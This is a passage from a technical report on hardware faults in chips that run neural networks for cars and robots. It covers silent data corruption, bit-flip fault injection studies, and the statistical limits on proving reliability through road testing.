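FIT figures normally assume a constant failure rate. This is convenient because 1,000 chips running for an hour then provide as much evidence as one chip running for 1,000 hours. The assumption is reasonable for neutron strikes, since a neutron is as likely to hit a new chip as an old one, but it is a poor fit for wear because it implies that a five-year-old bearing is no more likely to fail than a new one.

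Recent evidence from data centres doesn't fit a constant rate either. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded when GPUs at ByteDance first gave silently wrong results. A quarter of the cases appeared in tests before the GPUs entered service, another quarter in the first two months of use, 10% in the next four months and 40% at around one year. If the in-service cases had been spread evenly over a year, each month would have had about 6%, but the first two months averaged 12.5% and the next four averaged 2.5%. The study covers only a few dozen GPUs and doesn't report how many GPUs of each age were running, so it's uncertain how the rate changes with age.

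Researchers also disagree about what causes the late failures. Zheng and colleagues blame ageing, citing an analysis by the supplier that found electrical resistance drifting under heavy use. Mitra and colleagues attribute early failures at Google to manufacturing defects that get worse, and point out that these chips fail long before normal ageing should matter. Both could be right if heavy use wears out the weakest chips first. In either case, passing a test on the first day is weak evidence that a chip will still work correctly at the end of its first year.

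### Why defective chips pass their tests

The simplest reason checks miss faults is that testing time is limited. According to Mitra and colleagues, chipmakers often regard more than a few minutes of testing per chip as impractical. But a marginal chip may fail at only a few combinations of voltage, temperature and clock speed. Testing every combination of ten values of each, at five minutes per combination, would take 83 hours.

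The tests also look for simplified faults, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1, and real defects are more complicated. Mitra and colleagues cite an estimate that, for one class of defect, more than 90% of detections can't be explained by the faults the tests were designed to find. This means the tests catch most of these defects by chance.

A calculation that can expose a defect may not do so every time, because whether the defect causes an error can depend on what else the chip has just been doing. Vavelidou and colleagues modified ordinary programs to carry out individual instructions twice and compare the answers, which often differ even when the chip's defect is permanent. Among more than 3,000 servers that Google suspected or knew to be defective, the modified programs detected 100, and the new checks found 39% more than the programs' original checks did.

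The researchers then ran the failing instructions in isolation for 100 hours per processor core, using the inputs that had failed before. Only one of the servers they tested this way produced the error again. A short self-test when a car starts could easily miss such a defect.

Repeating a test makes it more likely to catch a fault, but it can take many runs. Lei and colleagues trained a small language model 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and only one run went wrong. At that rate, a single run has a 2% chance of revealing the fault, and it would take about 150 runs to have a 95% chance. The errors also depended on the size of the numbers in the calculation. When the researchers scaled them up or down, the errors appeared in some ranges and disappeared in others.

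The GPU supplier's diagnostic tests, which take hours, caught only two of eight faulty machines in the same study. All eight had passed a strict screening before they entered service, so their faults were unusually hard to detect. Lei and colleagues cite another report in which such tests caught about 70%. Zheng and colleagues found that standard tests missed more than 60% of their defective GPUs.

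Memory protection doesn't catch every fault. Most large chips use an error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the memory can detect and repair a flipped bit. Nvidia uses beam tests to decide how much ECC to build in (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024, *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes Under Neutron Beam*). But as *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains, a flip inside the arithmetic circuits happens before the result reaches memory. The memory then stores the wrong result with ECC bits that match it, so ECC detects no error. Lei and colleagues also found a flipped bit in memory that ECC should have caught but didn't.

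### Silent data corruption in computer fleets

Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without signaling an error. Papers from Meta and Google made it widely known in 2021. By the following year, Meta (2022) had run more than 68 million tests on its servers, averaging about a minute each, but the tests still missed faults that appeared between them or only with data they didn't use. Meta (2025) describes a case in which a single wrong calculation made rows of data disappear. It also says that engineers had once reduced bit flips from temporary disturbances to about one fault per million devices.

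Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 in every million chips at Google have defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 of the 5,000 corrupt data silently. Across 11 computing platforms, the number that did so ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations.

The most recent measurements come from training large language models. Lei and colleagues added checks to ByteDance's training software to flag suspicious calculations and repeat them when the GPU is idle. Zheng and colleagues replayed failed training steps on different groups of GPUs and looked for the first number that differed. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) cites six incidents during a 54-day training run at Meta. According to Zheng and colleagues, that run used 16,000 GPUs.

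| Fleet | Hardware observed | Detection method | Silent corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Mitra and colleagues) | 11 platforms, number of chips not stated | Tests before and during service, crash records, checks in software | About 1,000 chips per million |
| ByteDance (Lei and colleagues) | 35 million GPU-hours, total fleet not stated | Checks during training | 18 incidents on 13 GPUs, or about 510 incidents per billion GPU-hours |
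| ByteDance (Zheng and colleagues) | Not stated | Replay of failed training steps | 40 defective GPUs, no rate possible |
| Meta training run | 16,000 GPUs for 54 days | Not stated | 6 incidents, or about 290 per billion GPU-hours |

These rates are averages over many healthy chips and a few defective ones that make mistakes repeatedly, so they don't describe any individual chip. Google's known defective AI accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong results per billion hours of checking, or about one every six weeks. If one chip in 1,000 is like that, the average over all chips is roughly 900 per billion hours, which is not far from the ByteDance and Meta figures, although each company counts errors differently.

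Removing faulty chips reduces the number of incidents. Lei and colleagues recorded 13 incidents in the first half of their observation period and only five in the second, after ByteDance had taken faulty GPUs out of service. They traced every incident to a permanent fault. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure, so engineers might have missed the other 15 without the checks.

### From data centres to cars, robots and drones

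Much of this should apply to machines in the field. Factory tests for car chips are also limited, and ECC can't detect a wrong sum in a car or a data centre. Marginal defects may show up more often in cars, because a car's temperature and supply voltage vary more than a cooled server's.

The rates are much less transferable. Training keeps GPUs at full load for months, while a private car is parked most of the day. Carmakers also tend to demand stricter screening of chips. Even two generations of the same product line can differ. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed 11.7 million GPU-hours on a US research computer and found that memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on Nvidia's H100 as on the older A100. If car chips were faulty as often as Google's, a fleet of 4,000 cars with one chip each would contain about four chips that silently corrupt data.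 This gives carmakers a reason to measure the rate, but four is a poor estimate of what they would find. Data centres also provide no evidence about drifting lidars, worn brakes or salt in a drone's motors.

Errors are harder to detect in a deployed machine than in training. ByteDance's checks slowed training by only 0.86%, partly because training already repeats some calculations, and engineers can return to a saved copy of the model when they find an error. A car can't undo a failure to brake, but it can be tested while it is parked. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) points out that a cloud company can test a machine only when no customer is using it, so a GPU can go bad during a training run of several months. A driverless taxi could test its chips every time it charges, although a test in a cool depot may miss a defect that appears only on a hot road.

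### Machines that track their own ageing

Chin and colleagues propose that machines continually estimate how worn they are and change their behaviour to match. The machine would give its power supply, sensors, memory and processor each a health score from 1 (healthy) to 0 (failed), based on physical models of wear. As the scores fell, it would switch to smaller AI models, plan less far ahead and drop less important tasks. Near the end of its life, it would shut down all but its most essential functions.

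In their simulations of a marine vehicle, a system that ignored its own wear performed well early in a long mission and then got steadily worse, even though no single part failed. The problem is plausible, and a robot that plans its route around the battery it actually has should do better than one that assumes a new battery. But they report no results from real machines and acknowledge several difficulties. Models of wear are more accurate in some conditions than in others. Parts also affect one another, as when heat ages the battery and the processor together, and engineers can't work out all of these interactions in advance. Monitoring also uses computing power, which a worn machine has less of. The researchers also worry that a machine might make important decisions its designers never authorised, so they want clear, auditable rules for each change of mode and human oversight where possible.

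Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no difference in temperature, clock speed, ECC counts or the other standard signals, so a health score based on those signals would have rated the defective chips as healthy. Tracking wear seems much more promising for batteries, which decline gradually and measurably, than for silent corruption, where the only reliable sign is a wrong answer.

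Switching to a smaller model also has drawbacks in a car. The smaller model will have its own weaknesses, so engineers would have to test it as thoroughly as the main one, and it would take over just when its sensors were performing worst.

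## What does a hardware fault do to a neural network that steers a machine?

Most hardware faults in a chip that runs a neural network make no difference to the machine, but in simulation a few have made a car leave its lane in under two seconds. A neural network is the type of learned model that most driverless cars and many robots use. It passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights and adds up the results, and these sums become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer's output might be the name of an object or the path the car should follow.

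Researchers study these faults through fault injection, which means flipping bits on purpose and comparing the output with that of a fault-free run.

### One flipped bit, from memory to steering

Many networks use 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which one bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent (a power of two) and 23 give the fraction. The number 0.5 is 1 × 2^(−1). The format adds 127 to every exponent to represent negative ones, so the exponent bits of 0.5 hold 126, or 01111110 in binary. If the first of those eight bits flips, the stored exponent becomes 254 and the number becomes 2^127, or about 1.7 × 10^38. If the last fraction bit flips, the number changes by only 2^(−24), or about 6 × 10^(−8).

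Suppose a small neural network calculates how far to the left a car should move within its lane. Its last layer has two inputs, 0.8 and 1.0, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3 respectively. The correct answer is 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.10 metres.

| Bit that flips | New weight | Where the car should go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 10 cm left |
| Last fraction bit | 0.50000006 | 10 cm left, plus about 50 nanometres |
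| First fraction bit | 0.75 | 30 cm left |
| Last exponent bit | 1.0 | 50 cm left |
| Sign bit | −0.5 | 70 cm right |
| First exponent bit | 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.4 × 10^38 metres left |

A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 80 cm to spare on each side, so the flipped sign bit would take it almost to the edge of the lane. Flipping the first exponent bit causes a much larger error, but it is easier to catch because a simple range check can reject a target 10^38 metres away. A target 70 cm to the right would pass that check, and the control software would turn it into an ordinary steering command.

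The damage also depends on how long the error lasts. If the flip hits a temporary value, the network overwrites it when processing the next camera frame. At 20 frames per second, a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 75 cm between frames. If the flip hits a weight in memory, the network uses the wrong weight in every frame until the computer reloads the model, even though the fault itself was transient.

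Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied such lasting errors in OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. Its network's last layers calculate distances and speeds directly, as in the example above, so no later step could hide an error in them.

### What hides a fault

An error that starts earlier in a network has to pass through several operations that can erase it. One is ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If a value should be −3 and a fault turns it into −3,000, the next layer receives zero either way. Another is max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. It removes many errors that make a value smaller, but an error that makes a value much larger gets through.

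Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, measured how often this happens. They simulated four image-recognition networks on a generic AI chip and injected 3,000 random bit flips, one per run, into each of the small circuits that hold a bit between calculations. In AlexNet, a network from 2012, ReLU and pooling erased about 84% of the faults before the last layer. About 5.5% of the faults that reached the last layer changed the network's answer.

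Rounding and clipping also limit the effect of a flipped bit. Many AI chips multiply 8-bit whole numbers, add up the products in a 32-bit register, then scale the sum back down to 8 bits. Scaling drops the lowest bits of the sum, so a flip there usually disappears. Clipping keeps the result between −128 and 127, so even a huge error in the sum has only a limited effect on the output. In *Single-Event Upset Analysis of a Systolic Array based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2024) ran 10 million circuit-level simulations of such a chip. Flips in the 32-bit registers were fairly unlikely to reach the output, but they caused the largest errors when they did.

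### What spreads it

AI chips save energy by fetching a number once and using it in many calculations, so an error in that number can spread to all of them. *FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) calculates how far a single flipped bit can spread in NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from Nvidia. A flip in a partly finished sum affects one of a layer's output values. A flip in a weight or an input on its way to the multipliers affects up to 16. A flip in one of the main control circuits, which hold settings such as the number format, can corrupt the whole layer. These circuits contain about 11% of the accelerator's flip-flops (circuits that store one bit each), and only about 9.5% of the faults in them had no effect on the result.

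A bit flip can cause a larger error in a number format with a wider range. Li and colleagues compared two 32-bit formats that place the binary point differently. One can represent numbers up to about two million, the other only up to 32. A random flip changed AlexNet's answer 7.19% of the time with the wide format and about 240 times less often with the narrow one.

Normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to keep them in a convenient range, can either hide or spread an error. In 2017, Li and colleagues found that it hid errors in AlexNet because it scaled each faulty value against the correct values around it, and they recommended using such layers where possible. *CREATE* (Xie, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that normalisation spread errors in a large language model that plans a robot's tasks. Such models are transformers, a newer type of network that normally contains a few values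 far larger than the rest. Normalisation uses the average of all the values, so one wrong value can distort the others. In one example, a fault moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93. The 2017 advice therefore doesn't apply to every modern network.

### From bit flips to failure rates

Li and colleagues estimate a failure rate by multiplying the rate of bit flips per megabit of memory, the number of megabits, and the probability that a flip changes the network's answer. One of their examples is the main buffer of Eyeriss, a research accelerator, scaled to a newer manufacturing process. It holds 6.125 megabits, and they assume 20.49 flips per megabit per billion hours, or about 125 flips per billion hours for the whole buffer. With ConvNet, a small five-layer network, 69.7% of flips changed the answer, which gives about 87 failures per billion hours (FIT). With AlexNet, only 0.16% did, which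 gives 0.2 FIT. The same memory was over 400 times as likely to cause a failure with ConvNet as with AlexNet. Both figures assume that the buffer has no error correction.

He and colleagues applied the idea to NVDLA's flip-flops, using 46 million injections. The car industry's limit is 10 FIT for a whole driving chip, and the flip-flops take up about 2% of the chip's area, so the researchers gave them a limit of 0.2 FIT. Without protection, the failure rate for Yolo, a network that detects objects, was 9.5 FIT, nearly 50 times that limit. A fault counted as a failure if it changed the detector's precision score by more than 10%. Even when the researchers assumed perfect protection for the main control circuits, three image-recognition networks exceeded 0.2 FIT.

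A commercial chip came closer, meeting the requirements of the middle safety classes for cars but missing those of the strictest, ASIL D, in all four of its configurations. Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, injected over two million faults for each of three networks into a circuit-level model of the chip. The most sensitive parts included the circuits that direct the flow of data and those that decode the weights. The sensitivity ranking of the other parts depended on which network was running, so protection designed around one network may be inadequate for another.

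The networks in the 2017 study are now old, but later measurements are similar. In a 2025 retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li and colleagues collected results from several research groups. The probability that a fault would reach a network's output ranged from about 0.1% to 1.6%, and two driving networks were near the bottom of that range. Similar bits also seem to matter in newer designs. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports that flipping a few of the lowest bits in an image-recognition transformer's weights barely affects its accuracy.

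### Wrong answers and dangerous answers

In *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference*, Rahman, Laskar and Li (2024) compared hardware faults with the ordinary mistakes that networks make on healthy chips. They sorted photographs into groups such as people, large animals and four-wheeled vehicles, and counted a mistake as safety-critical if it would probably make a car react wrongly. For example, a car will probably still brake if it mistakes a bus for a taxi, but may not if it mistakes the bus for an albatross.

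They tested 30 networks. In each, they injected 3,000 faults while it classified images it normally got right, and another 3,000 while it classified images it normally got wrong. Only about 1% to 4% of the faults changed the answer. But when an answer did change, the new mistake was safety-critical about 26% of the time on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, and 37% of the time on CIFAR-100, a smaller collection. Those shares were 4.1 and 2.3 times the shares among the networks' ordinary mistakes. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures between Algorithmic Inaccuracy and Transient Hardware Faults* (Laskar, Rahman and colleagues, 2022), gives examples such as a man classified as a mushroom and a baby classified as a snail.

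The fourfold figure applies only after a mistake has happened, so it doesn't show that hardware faults are four times as dangerous as ordinary mistakes. On ImageNet, the networks got about a quarter of the images wrong without any fault, and about 6% of those mistakes were safety-critical, which is roughly 1.5% of all images. When a fault occurred, it led to a safety-critical mistake in about 0.3% to 1% of runs, and hardly any runs on real chips have a fault. Ordinary mistakes were therefore by far the larger danger in this test. Hardware faults would account for a larger share of the danger in a network that made fewer mistakes of its own.

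### Robots and whole driving systems

A robot's actions affect the situation it must respond to next, whereas a classifier just gives one answer per image. Xie and colleagues studied the effects of hardware faults on JARVIS-1, an AI agent that plays the video game Minecraft. A language model plans the task, for example by splitting "make a stone pickaxe" into steps, and a smaller network controls each movement. The researchers flipped random bits in the results of both networks' calculations and repeated every trial at least 100 times.

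With faults in the planner, the success rate collapsed when about one bit in 50 million was wrong. With faults in the controller, it held up until about one bit in 10,000 was wrong, a rate 5,000 times as high. Xie and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference. First, the controller makes a new decision at every step, so it can correct an earlier mistake, whereas one bad instruction from the planner can misdirect the agent for a long time. Second, the planner has the normalisation problem described above. The planner's size may also contribute, because it does about 50 times as much arithmetic per run and so makes more errors at the same error rate.

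The timing of errors also mattered. Errors while the agent was looking for trees mostly sent it slightly off course, but errors while it was chopping one down could ruin the task. These error rates are far higher than cosmic rays would cause, because the study was about chips that run at reduced voltage to save battery power. Mistakes are also easier to recover from in Minecraft than on a road, where a later decision can't undo a collision.

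Zhao and colleagues tested a whole driving system, OpenPilot, in the CARLA driving simulator. In each 60-second run, the car started at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. They flipped two bits in the network's weights, because common memory protection can correct one flipped bit but not two. They tried four traffic situations, including a car cutting in and a sudden full stop ahead.

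When the researchers flipped two bits chosen at random, the car got dangerously close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of runs and left its lane in 1%, the same share as with no fault. There were no collisions. They then searched for the bits that would distort the planned path most. When they flipped those bits, still at random times, the car got too close in 31% of runs and left its lane in 68%. It hit the vehicle ahead in 21.5% of runs and had a side collision in 59%. Nearly all of the harmful flips were in sign or exponent bits.

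OpenPilot's human supervisor might prevent some of these crashes. But when the researchers also picked the worst moment for the fault, flips that steered the car right created a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average, which leaves the driver little time to react.

The contrast is even sharper in robots that use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and spoken or written instructions directly into movements. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), 300 random flips in a model's weights did no harm in simulated tasks, while three chosen flips cut its success rate from 88% to zero in 50 trials. The paper studies deliberate attacks, and random faults are very unlikely to hit those three bits. But its results show that random flips can look harmless even in a model with a few extremely sensitive bits.

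### How many injections are enough?

Nobody can test every possible fault. Zhao and colleagues cite a count of more than 53 billion possible two-bit flips in one production driver-assistance system. Researchers therefore take a random sample, much as pollsters do. If a fraction p of faults cause failures, the number of injections needed to estimate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is about:

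n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

If 2% of faults cause failures and a margin of half a percentage point is good enough, n is about 3,000, which is what both Li and Rahman used for each of their samples. The total number of possible faults hardly affects n, just as a poll of a large country needs about as many people as a poll of a small one.

Measuring rare failures takes far more injections, because a margin of error of half a percentage point is useless if the true failure rate is 0.01%. To estimate a one-in-a-million failure probability to within 10% of its value, researchers would need about 384 million injections. Circuit-level simulation is too slow for that many. A study by He and colleagues would have taken more than 100 million processor-hours that way, by their estimate, so they ran it in software after checking their method against 60,000 circuit-level injections.

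Finding no failures in a small sample is weak evidence that failures are rare. After n injections without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3 ÷ n. If 400 runs with random faults produced no collisions, the collision probability could still be as high as about 0.75%. At that rate, about 400 million of the 53 billion two-bit flips could cause a collision.

The formula also assumes that the injected faults resemble real ones. This assumption, called the fault model, can matter more than the sample size. A simpler method, which flips one bit in one software value, underestimated NVDLA's failure rate by a factor of up to 25 in a study by He and colleagues. It missed faults that spread to many values and faults in the control circuits.

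Tyagi, Gan and colleagues (2022) also point out in *Thales* that most software tools for simulating faults are equally likely to place one in any weight or intermediate value. On a real chip, a number is more likely to suffer a fault the longer it stays in the circuits. In the networks they examined, this probability differed by as much as a factor of 100 between layers. When they corrected for these differences, faults reduced accuracy far more than the usual tools had estimated.

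Most of these experiments also flip bits only once, as a neutron might. A permanent fault, such as a defective multiplier, can cause the same mistake in every frame, so the next frame may not correct it. Every incident that Lei and colleagues recorded at ByteDance came from a permanent fault. Testing millions more random flips would reveal little about defective chips, though it would make the estimate for neutrons more precise.

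### Do neural networks tolerate faults by nature?

According to the 2025 retrospective, people used to believe that neural networks were largely immune to hardware faults because they can cope with small disturbances in their inputs. Li and colleagues say their work disproved this, since a single fault can cause a safety violation. Yet they also describe image-recognition networks as naturally highly resilient. Both statements are true, because a network can be resilient on average and still fail under the worst faults.

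An average failure probability can mislead because it hides differences between bits. Suppose flipping the first exponent bit of a 32-bit number always ruined the network's answer and flipping any other bit never did. The average failure probability would be 1 ÷ 32, or about 3%, within the range Rahman and colleagues measured. The failures in their networks weren't quite so concentrated, but most of the safety-critical mistakes did come from a handful of high exponent bits.

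For random faults, the average effect is the right number to use, because a cosmic ray is as likely to hit a harmless bit as a sensitive one, and only an attacker can choose the worst bits. But the average has to come from a realistic fault model and enough injections to catch the rare, serious cases. It also has to reflect how the machine is used, because the same fault has very different consequences on an empty road and behind a braking truck.

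Even a correct average failure rate may be too high. A million cars running around the clock accumulate 8.76 billion hours a year. At the 9.5 FIT that He and colleagues calculated for unprotected flip-flops, those cars would have about 83 failures a year, compared with about two at the 0.2 FIT budget. Many of the 83 would be a single bad frame that the next frame corrects. An injection study of the chip alone can't measure how many would lead to a crash, because that depends on the rest of the car.

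## How much testing would a reliability claim need?

The most direct way to find out how often a whole car fails is to drive it and count the failures. The rarer the failures, the longer engineers have to drive to see enough of them to estimate the rate.

### The zero-failure rule

If a machine fails at a constant rate of r failures per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−rt). At one failure per 1,000 hours, it would run for 3,000 hours without a failure only about 5% of the time, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. An engineer who sees 3,000 hours without a failure therefore has good reason to think the rate is lower than one per 1,000 hours.

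To show with confidence C that the rate is no higher than r, the engineer needs this many hours without a failure:

t = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

The numerator is about 3 at 95% confidence and 4.6 at 99%. The limit of 3 ÷ n for fault injections comes from the same formula. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. Ten thousand machines running without pause would need about 34 years, or about 54 if one failed along the way.

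"95% confidence" means that a machine with a rate above r would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the machine is good enough. If a company tested 100 designs that were all slightly too dangerous, about five would pass, and the company could claim 95% confidence in each of those five.

The rule applies to software as well as to parts that break at random. Littlewood (2000) points out in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that nobody knows when something will next trigger a design flaw, so the failures are unpredictable in use.

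*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) applies the rule to IEC 61508, the general safety standard for electronic systems. At 95% confidence, showing a limit of one failure per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without a failure. A limit of one per 100 million hours, which belongs to the standard's strictest class, takes 300 million. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for that class, while another says such high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

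### Why fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough

In 1993, two NASA engineers worked out what this means for life-critical software such as flight controls. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, took a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour mission. That corresponds to one failure every 10 billion hours on average. They then calculated how long engineers would wait, on average, to see a single failure:

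| Copies on test | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate, so a useful test would take even longer. By the zero-failure rule, 10,000 copies would have to run without a failure for about 342 years to reach 95% confidence. Butler and Finelli thought that cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies of an aircraft system to be tested. Car companies can test thousands of cars, but they still could not run a test for 342 years.

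Engineers might hope to save time by fixing each bug they find, plotting how the failure rate falls, and extending the curve. Formulas for doing this are called reliability growth models. Butler and Finelli tried one on data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of its inputs after the first bug fix and on 0.08% after the sixth. In the fitted curve, each fix cut the failure rate by about three-quarters. If the program handled 10 inputs per second, the curve would reach the required rate after 23 fixes.

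The 23rd bug to be fixed would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs, and finding it would take 340,000 years on average. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These times are shorter than the 1.14 million years in the table, but still far too long for testing to be practical.

Even these figures assume that the curve continues far beyond the data and that every fix works. Littlewood gives reasons to doubt both. In one command-and-control system, the average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Engineers tend to find the most frequent bugs first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and less worth finding. In some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each show up only about once in 5,000 years of use.

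A fix can also introduce a new bug, and the earlier record doesn't limit how bad that bug might be. Littlewood's cautious approach is to treat the repaired program as new and count failure-free hours from zero.

Driverless cars have a similar problem with disengagements by their safety drivers. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, fitted growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo had reported over 51 months. The better models gave similar medians of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. They recommend using such forecasts to plan tests but not to decide whether a car is safe, because the latest update may have broken the trend, which the model won't reflect until the next failure.

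### What a clean record says about the future

*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) showed that a machine that has run for a given number of hours without failure has only about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing.

A simple version of the calculation starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours, the chance of another t clean hours is then:

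t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a failure would have a 50% chance of driving another 10 million without one, and a 10% chance of driving another 90 million. It would have a 95% chance of driving only about another 530,000 miles without a failure.

The formula is pessimistic because engineers usually know something about a machine before they test it. But it shows how little the test adds. If a new airliner flew 5,000 clean hours before certification, the formula would give it a 1 in 200,000 chance of completing a billion more clean hours. Strigini returned to this example in December 2025, in the mailing-list discussion where Koopman had warned about software updates. Strigini wrote that most large airliners have turned out to have low accident rates, but the regulator has to decide beforehand whether a new type will be one of the exceptions.

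### From 275 million miles to 11 billion

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, its makers would have to drive it about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

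A safe car could easily fail this test. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in 275 million miles, so it would pass only 5% of the time. A car 20% safer would pass about 9% of the time, and even a car ten times as safe would fail about one time in four.

To show that a self-driving car is safer than human drivers, researchers have to compare their death rates. Suppose the car is 20% safer. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the car about 43. But a count that averages 43 typically varies by about 6.6 (the square root of 43) through chance alone. For 95% confidence, the researchers need a gap of 1.645 times that, or about 11 deaths, which is the gap they expect. Since the car's count is about as likely to come out above 43 as below it, the test would detect the improvement only about half the time.

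To detect it 80% of the time, they need more miles:

n = a × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (h − a))²

Here h is the human death rate per mile and a is the car's. The test would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the 100 cars. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, so small improvements are especially hard to prove. A 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculations for injuries and crashes, which are much more common:

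| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a human-level rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Detect a 20% improvement 80% of the time | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All of these figures are based on a known, fixed human rate, but the US death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. Many crashes also go unreported. One estimate puts the true crash rate at about twice the reported one, so a company that records every scrape could look worse than it is.

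Derek Jones objected in the 2025 mailing-list discussion that 100 cars is an arbitrary number. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Jones called the 400 years that Kalra and Paddock give for this distance "just silly". The arithmetic is right, and Waymo's fleet has already driven more than 200 million miles. But Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation, and 100,000 cars on public roads already are mass operation. A fleet that size would produce evidence quickly, but only by exposing the public to the risk. If the cars were five times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 34 people in the first year instead of about seven.

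### Conservative Bayesian inference

Before a car goes on the road, its makers have run simulations, checked parts of the design and perhaps added a simple emergency system. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with the results of road testing. An assessor states how probable each possible failure rate is before the test (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the results.

A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and no one has good grounds for so much detail. When a test produces no failures, the made-up details can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference lets the assessor state only what the evidence supports, then uses the least favourable prior consistent with those statements.

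Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, give an example for driverless cars. (This is a different team from the one that flipped bits in OpenPilot.) It works as follows:

1. The company designs its car to be 100 times as safe as human drivers, with 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% confident that the car has reached this goal.
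2. The assessor wants 95% confidence in a weaker claim, that the car is at least as safe as human drivers.
3. Many priors fit the 90% statement. For a test without deaths, the worst of them puts the whole 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human death rate. Cars just above the human rate are too dangerous, but they are the hardest of the dangerous cars to catch.
4. The assessor updates this prior with the clean miles and finds the distance at which confidence reaches 95%.

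To see why the update works, suppose that 900 of 1,000 car designs have reached the goal and the other 100 are slightly worse than human drivers. If each design drives 69 million miles, about 893 of the good designs and 47 of the bad ones would finish without a death. Good designs would then make up 95% of the 940 with a clean record. The assessor therefore needs 69 million clean miles instead of 275 million.

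For other levels of prior confidence, the distance is:

n = ln[(c ÷ (1 − c)) × ((1 − θ) ÷ θ)] ÷ (p − ε)

Here θ is the prior confidence, c is the confidence the assessor wants, p is the death rate in the claim and ε is the rate the company was aiming for. The result depends heavily on θ:

| Confidence before the test that the car has reached its goal | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
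| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the assessor was already confident enough before any driving. The method also can't support a claim stricter than the company's original goal, no matter how far the car drives, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

So the method relies on the prior for much of the evidence that road testing would otherwise have to provide, and 90% confidence that a car is 100 times as safe as human drivers is a very strong belief to start with. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety system that uses no learned model, which engineers can check by conventional means. Engineers could also look at how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be sound. But the researchers acknowledge that it is still unclear how to justify such a strong prior. Unforeseen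 conditions make this harder, because engineers can check a safety system only against hazards they know about.

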